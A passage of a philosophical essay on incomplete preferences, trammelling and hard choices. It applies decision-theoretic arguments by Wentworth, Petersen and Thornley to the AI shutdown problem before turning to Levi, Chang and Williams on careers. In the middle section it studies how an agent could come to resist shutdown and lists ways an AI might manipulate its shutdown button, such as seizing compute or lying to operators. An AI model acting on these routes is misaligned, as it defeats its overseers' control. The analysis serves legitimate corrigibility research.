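v(B) − f ≤ v(A), because the agent refuses to pay for B when it has A, and

v(A+) − f ≤ v(B), because it refuses to pay for A+ when it has B.

Adding these gives v(A+) − v(A) ≤ 2f. The refusals are therefore evidence of a gap only if A+ is worth over 2f more than A. An observer can check this by testing whether the agent will pay more than 2f to move directly from A to A+.

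An agent that follows the veto rule passes this test, because one function always blocks the switch between law and music. An agent that follows maximality might fail it, because the functions do not all rank a slightly worse version of B below A.

Wentworth uses the test to explain why shutdown is a hard problem. Designers want an AI to pursue one set of goals while the shutdown button is unpressed and another once someone presses it. They also want it to use no resources to influence whether the button is pressed. A standard expected utility maximizer cannot behave this way, because the behaviour reveals a gap in the AI's preferences.

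He also claims that such gaps tend to close through the kind of contract in the pizza example, which here means switching from A to B as often as from B to A+. Commenters on the post explained that this contract would be harmful even though the button would be pressed as often as before, because the AI would cause a press in some situations where people did not want one and prevent it in others where they did.

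Petersen replied that the revealed preferences of a DSM agent are immune to trammelling, since there will always be options between which DSM does not force a choice. Wentworth asked for a worked case in which such switches become available with some probability. For such a case, suppose the person in the career example will start with A or B, each with probability 1/2. If they start with A, they can swap it for B, and if they start with B, they can swap it for A+. Each swap lowers the value of the outcome by 0.2 points under both functions.

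| Plan | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 5 | 5.5 |
| Accept only the swap from A to B | -0.1 | 9.9 |
| Accept only the swap from B to A+ | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Accept both swaps | 5.3 | 5.8 |

Accepting both swaps is unanimously better than refusing both, so DSM forbids the plan of refusing both if the person applies it before they know where they will start. The other three plans remain permissible, as we would expect from Petersen's argument. But each includes paying to switch between law and music, which Wentworth wanted to rule out.

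Accepting both swaps beats refusing both whenever each costs less than 0.5, which is half of what A+ adds to A, and the refusals reveal a gap under exactly the same condition. So in this case, an agent that has a value set and plans ahead can never reveal a gap, because the refusals that would reveal it are unanimously worse than accepting both swaps. If the starting chances were unequal, the agent could randomize one of the swaps, as in the pizza example.

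The case supports Wentworth's view of conduct but does not refute Petersen's theorems, which concern permissibility and exclude chance events. It depends on the agent counting a change in probabilities as an improvement, as any agent with a value set does. The Stochastic Dominance principle that Francis and Gustafsson defend has the same implication when the swaps are free.

### Whether trammelling could make an agent resist shutdown

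In reply to Wentworth's later post, Thornley accepts that agents that stick to their plans do get trammelled. In the souring pump, the agent acts as if it were indifferent between A and B and preferred both to A-. Thornley still denies that this endangers shutdown, arguing that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but cannot remove or reverse a preference the agent already has.

Thornley's proposal at this stage used a principle called Timestep Dominance, under which an agent prefers one lottery to another if the first gives at least as much expected utility for each possible shutdown time and more for at least one. In the paperclip example, the agent therefore prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it, and Thornley concludes that filling the gaps in its preferences will leave this preference in place.

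That conclusion would follow for an agent with a value set, because a sharpening never reverses a preference. But the agent in Thornley's proposal violates Independence, so no value set represents its preferences. If it came to prefer a long life with two paperclips to a short life with one, and applied that preference to the parts of larger lotteries, it could end up resisting shutdown.

Thornley argues against this possibility. Repeated choice can create such a preference only if the agent first has to choose between getting one of those two lives for certain and getting the other for certain. It would be tempted to resist later only if it faced lotteries that include lives it had earlier given zero probability. He expects a competent agent to give zero probability only to contradictions and to update on evidence in the usual way, so it would not later give those lives a positive probability.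 He also suggests that a trammelled agent might reliably choose B over A- and still be unwilling to pay to make B more likely. He described these ideas as new and said he was not yet confident in them.

Even if he is right, the case with two swaps is a problem for Timestep Dominance. Suppose that A and A+ are long lives, B is a short one, and each swap lowers utility by 0.2. Accepting both swaps gives the agent 0.8 more if its life is long and 0.2 less if its life is short. Neither plan dominates the other, so the principle permits the agent to refuse the swaps but does not require it to. Thornley's 2025 paper ranks options using further conditions that add up the expected utility for each length of life, and under these the agent would prefer to accept both.

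A commenter on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* similarly objected that the proposal allows an agent to avoid trammelling but does not forbid trammelling. The commenter also doubted that training could make an agent refuse such bargains reliably. A person with a gap between two options would almost certainly give up a dollar on one to gain a billion on the other if the two were equally likely.

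Thornley relies on resistance costing the agent something however long it lives. If the cost fell only on long lives, accepting both swaps would dominate refusing them, and Timestep Dominance would require the agent to manipulate the button. The commenter suggested several ways this could happen:

- An AI that is writing a long-term plan might take computing power from the plan to seize the button, and lose nothing if it shuts down before anyone uses the plan.
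- An AI with idle capacity might have nothing better to do with it.
- Lying to the operators might be cheaper than collecting true information for them.
- A neglected button might break, so that keeping it working would be what costs resources.

Wentworth said he too had become reasonably optimistic about overcoming the problem. But he warned that replacing the veto rule with something like Caprice is not enough, because the designer must still check whether the agent's behavior shows a stable gap. Thornley's argument does not provide that check for an agent that can cross the gap by giving something up only in the lives that gain from crossing.

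## Whether an agent may settle its values by choosing

Suppose the person torn between law and music can take a pill that removes u2 from their value set. They would then prefer law and choose it. Another pill removes u1 and would make them prefer music. Each pill produces a complete sharpening with a known result, so maximality and E-admissibility permit the person to take either one. But this is weak support for changing one's values, because the person can't justify taking the law pill over the music pill by pointing out that it is permissible when both are.

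People also come to prefer a career in more familiar ways. One person might think hard about law and commit to it. Another might toss a coin, start the job it selects, and find after some years that habit has left them wanting nothing else. If the coin lands on law, these two people and the one who took the pill all have the same job and rank the two careers the same way. Valuing a change by the later choice it produces gives all three changes the same value, since each leads to a career worth 10 under u1 and 1 under u2. Philosophers who think it matters how the person came to prefer law ask what reason they had for giving up u2.

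### Choosing without resolving the conflict

Levi gives the strictest answer in his 1986 book. He holds that a person's value set contains every way of evaluating the options that their commitments leave open. To remove u2, the person must take on a stronger commitment, much as someone who rules out a hypothesis takes on a stronger belief. They therefore need a reason that doesn't assume u1. They can't cite law being better, since it is better only under u1. Nor can they cite the law firm's Friday deadline, which gives them a reason to accept some job by Friday but has no bearing on how much law matters compared with music. Levi concludes that the person may take a career without resolving the conflict, and should keep treating it as unresolved until inquiry settles it.

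By this standard the pill is the worst of the three, because it produces a conviction without any argument for it. Flipping the coin is a harmless way of getting to work on Monday, but the habit that follows is no reason to think u2 was mistaken. A commitment made only to meet the deadline gives no better reason to think so.

Someone might reply that they can't take a job without coming to prefer it, so they have to sharpen their values in order to act at all. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser answered this in their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*. A shopper who wants soup faces a shelf of identical tins. The shopper would rather have any tin than none, and sensibly takes one without preferring it to the others. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser call this picking, and they reserve "choosing" for a selection that rests on a preference. If people can pick, they don't need to sharpen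 their values in order to act.

Tossing a coin doesn't remove the need to pick, since someone has to decide which career heads will stand for. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) makes a related point about two equally good cupcakes. Tossing a coin between them is exactly as good as taking either one, so the option of tossing only turns a two-way tie into a three-way tie. A person who can choose to toss the coin for no reason could have chosen a cupcake the same way.

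Choosing between two careers differs from picking one of two tins, however. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) reserves "picking" for options that are equally good, where the person's reasons determine that either will do. If the options can't be compared, the person's reasons don't determine even that, and she says the person can only "plump" for one. Her example is Sartre's young man, who must either join the Free French or stay with his mother. On Sartre's account, he has no reasons to guide him before he decides, so he doesn't decide as a rational agent. Chang thinks we do choose careers as rational agents, so she looks for a description of that choice other than picking or plumping.

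Levi's position has another difficulty. Inquiry into whether law matters more than music might never end, because there might be nothing to find. Someone who chose law could then spend forty years as a lawyer without ever being entitled to rank law above music. That sounds odd, since people usually come to care about the work they took up. Levi can explain part of this without any change of values, because after forty years the lawyer has skills, clients and friends in the law, and the musical career still available is much worse than the original one. But this doesn't explain how someone could feel sure about law in the first week.

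### Creating a reason by committing

Chang's account allows for that person. She asks why a choice is hard when one option is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in others, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

She denies that the cause must be ignorance. A diner choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie is the authority on which tastes better to them right now. They may have all the information they need and still find neither tastier, even after adding whipped cream to the pie. The lack of a common unit is not the cause either, since no unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement plainly adds more to a life.

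Joseph Raz defends the remaining suggestion, that the options can't be compared. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable and you want the pear. Raz holds that wanting the pear isn't a reason that bears on the comparison, but it can still make taking the pear rational. Chang replies with a dilemma. If the want was relevant to the choice from the beginning, the comparison already included it, and Raz counts it twice. If it wasn't relevant, making it relevant puts you in a different choice situation, and Raz hasn't shown that anyone can choose rationally in the original one.

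Chang concludes that the options in hard choices are on a par. The difference in tastiness between the sorbet and the pie favours neither, but it isn't zero, as the difference between the sorbet and itself would be. She also claims that when our existing reasons are on a par, "we have the normative power to create will-based reasons" (from her paper, quoted in Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions*). By committing to law, the person gives themselves a new reason to be a lawyer, and may then have most reason to be one.

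Philosophy Break contrasts this with drifting, in which circumstances determine what you do. Chang regards some drifting as normal and even necessary, but thinks people who drift through all their major decisions give up the chance to stand for anything. Flipping a coin and then continuing out of habit looks like drifting. The pill gives the person a preference they haven't committed to, unless taking the pill is their way of committing.

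Chang lists three objections that people immediately raise to the idea that we can create reasons. It would apparently let us justify murder. Created reasons would be arbitrary in a way that reasons aren't. And the supposedly new reasons may be ordinary ones that arise when we adopt a policy. Restricting the creation of reasons to choices between options that are on a par answers the first objection, because existing reasons already forbid murder.

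The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer. A person who commits to law could have committed to music, and would then have had just as good a reason to be a musician. Nothing beforehand favours either commitment, and the same is true of the two pills. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang treats this freedom as the reason such powers matter, since they make some of our reasons "up to us". That explains why someone might value the power but doesn't show that we have it, and she concedes that creating a reason by willing it seems mysterious.

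Chang's argument against Raz can also be used against her own view. A commitment made after the comparison isn't counted twice, but it does seem to put the person in a new choice situation, where there is a reason to choose law that didn't exist before. Chang could accept this, since creating a reason is meant to change what one has reason to do. She then needs to explain why a commitment can create a reason when wanting the pear can't. The best answer is probably that a commitment is something the person does, while a want is something that happens to them, which would also distinguish a commitment from the effect of a pill.

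Adding a new reason also differs from dropping a value function because it replaces the functions, so it can remove an old preference. Suppose the new reason adds 10 points to every legal career under both functions. Law is then worth 20 under u1 and 11 under u2, so it is unanimously better than music, which is worth 0 and 10. Before the commitment, when law was worth 10 and 1, a superb musical post worth 11 under u1 and 21 under u2 was unanimously better than the legal career. After the commitment, law is better under u1 and the post is better under u2, so the person has a gap. Someone who had dropped u2 instead would still take the superb post, because under u1 it is worth 11 and law is worth 10.

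Chang can avoid this by applying her restriction afresh to each choice. The commitment then only fills gaps, so it has no force against the superb post, which the existing reasons favour. But filling gaps in this way can make the person's preferences intransitive. Consider a dull legal post worth -1 under u1 and 9 under u2. The commitment makes the person prefer the original legal career to music, and they prefer music to the dull post because music is better under both functions. Yet they still have a gap between the original legal career and the dull post, which the commitment doesn't close because both are legal careers. Dropping u2 gives a consistent ranking, with the original legal career worth 10, music 0 and the dull post -1.

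### Making up one's mind under indeterminacy

Chang rejects indeterminacy as an explanation of hard choices. She argues that if it were merely indeterminate which career is better, the person could always resolve the matter arbitrarily, and the choice wouldn't be hard. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, replies that choices under indeterminacy have the features she attributes to hard choices even when no values conflict.

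The main example in Williams's 2014 paper concerns Alpha, who cares only about what happens to him. Alpha is about to enter a machine, and a person called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. If Alpha pays a broker a small sum now, the broker will give Omega a great deal of money. If Omega is Alpha, Alpha should pay the broker, and if not, he should spend the small sum on a party. Williams holds that Alpha may do either, since each act is best on one way of resolving the indeterminacy. This rule amounts to E-admissibility. He adds that Alpha should choose at random, with chances that match the proportion of resolutions favouring each act.

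Like the narrowing that Elga discusses, the proposal then rules out the resolutions on which Alpha's act was a mistake. This keeps Alpha from investing and later selling the contract back at a loss. Williams offers two interpretations. On the cautious one, Alpha's state of mind stays as it was, and he merely keeps a record of which resolutions he may still act on, like a scoreboard. On the bolder one, which Williams calls mind-making, Alpha forms a new belief. The argument for it has four steps:

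- Alpha assumes that he acts rationally.
- On one resolution, rationality requires him to invest, and on the other it requires him to refuse.
- Alpha observes that he has invested.
- He therefore discards the resolution on which investing was irrational.

This answers Elga's complaint that narrowing changes opinions without evidence, because the act itself is the evidence.

But Alpha knows he chose at random. Had he refused, the same reasoning would have led him just as confidently to the opposite belief, so his act is no evidence about which resolution is right. Williams accepts that the judgement is arbitrary and groundless, and he doesn't want his framework to depend on this interpretation. The reasoning is easier to defend if there is no right answer, but then it is hard to see why Alpha should describe himself as responding to evidence.

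If we apply mind-making to the career case, the pill is unnecessary. Taking the law pill is best under u1 but not under u2, so a person who decides to take it has dropped u2 before taking the pill.

Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to toss a coin. A person who chooses at random takes law or music without having been disposed in advance to take that one. Tossing a coin is a third option, which E-admissibility forbids when the set contains only u1 and u2. It also favours neither function, so the person has no ground for dropping either. In the souring pump, someone whose coin landed on music may therefore still swap music for the slightly worse legal career, while someone who took music at random must refuse, even if both had the same chance of each career. Williams finds this bias toward deciding for oneself both intriguing and puzzling, but sees no argument that it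 is wrong.

The coin-tosser's choice of u2, then, could settle their values only with the help of habit. Suppose that for twenty years they have made every decision in line with u2. Lennertz (2022) asks a similar question about people with imprecise beliefs: if a rule requires someone always to act on one particular probability function, in what sense is that function not simply their state of belief? We could ask the same about the musician and u2. A possible answer is that the musician would still respond to an argument for u1, and someone who had only u2 would not.

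Sarah Moss defended a freer view in 2015, also about beliefs. She holds that a person with imprecise beliefs who has to act identifies with one precise view from their set. Their beliefs don't dictate which one, and they may later identify with another. She argues by analogy with moral dilemmas. Someone who must break one of two promises can decide which to keep, and stand by that decision, without concluding that the other promise had no weight. They might also change their mind overnight without learning anything new, and we wouldn't always call this irrational.

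Some behaviour fits this view better than it fits Williams's. Williams models a person classifying 99 borderline colour patches that run from red to orange, with 100 possible places for the boundary. Each time the person calls a patch red, the model discards the boundary that would have excluded it. After 90 such verdicts only ten boundaries remain, so the chance that the person calls patch 91 red is 9/10. It would be 9/100 if they saw that patch first. This captures the pressure people feel to keep saying "red". But once people finally call a patch "not red", those who go back over the last few patches tend to change their minds and call those "not red" too, without having learned anything new about the colours. Williams acknowledges that his model doesn't easily fit this, because he built it to keep verdicts consistent.

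The freedom Moss allows exposes agents to the souring pump. A person can identify with u2 when offered music and with u1 when offered the slightly worse legal career, and Moss can say that they made no mistake at either time. To criticize them, a defender of her view needs some norm of stability, which the analogy with moral dilemmas doesn't supply. A norm against changing one's mind merely because somebody has made an offer might be enough, and would still let people reconsider for other reasons.

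### The value of waiting

Levi's advice to inquire assumes that the person can put the conflict off. Elga devised a puzzle for Williams in which even a rewarded delay appears forbidden. A broker offers Alpha one extra point of utility for making the same decision five minutes later. Alpha expects to choose at random, with each option equally likely.

| Option | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
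|---|---|---|
| Invest now | 100 | -100 |
| Refuse now | 10 | -90 |
| Delay, expecting to choose at random | 56 | -94 |
| Delay, expecting to do what is best in that column | 101 | -89 |

In the third row, delaying is best in neither column, so E-admissibility forbids it, even though whatever Alpha does in five minutes will leave him a point better off than doing it now. Williams's bolder interpretation explains why Alpha should wait. If Alpha assumes that he will act rationally, then he expects to invest on the resolution that makes him Omega and to refuse on the other, so the last row applies and delay is best in both columns. But this interpretation requires Alpha to be certain, on each resolution, about a choice that he knows to be random.

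The same problem arises when waiting brings information. Suppose the person spends a year working part-time in both fields and loses one point by doing so. By the end they will have learned that one of the functions doesn't belong in the set. They might discover, for example, that u2 rested entirely on a wish to please a musical parent, and that they no longer care about this. Each function is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

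If u1 and u2 are candidates for the right function, we should value each finding by the function that remains after it. We then can't value this year of inquiry as we valued a random sharpening, because that would use u1 to value a musical career even when the person has discovered that u1 doesn't belong. That method would make the year worth 4 under u1 and 4.5 under u2, which is one point less than tossing a coin today under both functions.

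| Path | If u1 turns out to belong | If u2 turns out to belong |
|---|---|---|
| Law pill now | 10 | 1 |
| Music pill now | 0 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then choose | 9 | 9 |
| Take law now, keep both functions, switch if u2 belongs | 10 | 9 |

The last row assumes that a year in law reveals as much as a year of waiting, and that switching loses one point. On average, the law pill is worth 5.5, the music pill 5, waiting 9, and taking law with an open mind 9.5. These averages require u1 and u2 to share a scale. Waiting is better than either pill whenever the probability that u1 belongs is between 1/10 and 8/9. Outside that range, the person is confident enough that the inquiry isn't worth losing a point.

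Neither u1 nor u2 gives the discovery any value, so if the set contains only these two functions, E-admissibility forbids waiting when the person could take either pill. It permits waiting if the set also contains all their mixtures, because a person who gives weight to both functions has something to learn. Levi's insistence on including the mixtures therefore supports his advice to inquire.

Taking law with an open mind is at least as good as the law pill whatever the person learns, and eight points better if u2 belongs. Levi's separation between acting and resolving the conflict explains the gain, because the person can pursue a career without discarding the function that might turn out to be right. Hill describes a comparable separation for beliefs. Someone who has seen nine black balls in 15 draws from an urn of black and white balls might happily bet on black to win $15 or lose $10,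 yet have no preference about a bet to win $1.5 million or lose $1 million. If they have to choose at the higher stakes, they can either rely only on beliefs they hold with enough confidence or go on a hunch. Hill takes the person's utilities as settled, but values seem to allow something similar. The person might act on u1 when choosing an evening class and still refuse to let it decide their career.

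A lawyer who keeps both functions and still feels the pull of music may work less well or lie awake at night. If this makes the outcome c points worse, then at even chances the pill is better only when c is more than 4. A person who is 90% sure that u1 belongs should take the pill once c exceeds 0.8. The considered commitment may provide most of the pill's benefit, because a committed lawyer can stop deliberating and still recognize that they were wrong.

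All this supposes that there is something to find. Let q be the chance that the year settles the matter, and suppose the person takes law if it doesn't. At even chances the year is worth its one-point cost only if

10q + 5.5(1 − q) − 1 > 5.5,

which means that q must be more than 2/9, or about 22%. If law and music are on a par, as Chang believes of many such careers, inquiry has no fact to uncover and q is zero. The person usually doesn't know this at the beginning. Each year that fails to settle the question is some evidence that no later year will, so the case for inquiry weakens and the case for committing grows. At that point a commitment still has an advantage over the pill. The committed lawyer can reconsider if an unexpected finding supports u2, but someone who took the pill has lost the values that would make the finding matter to them.
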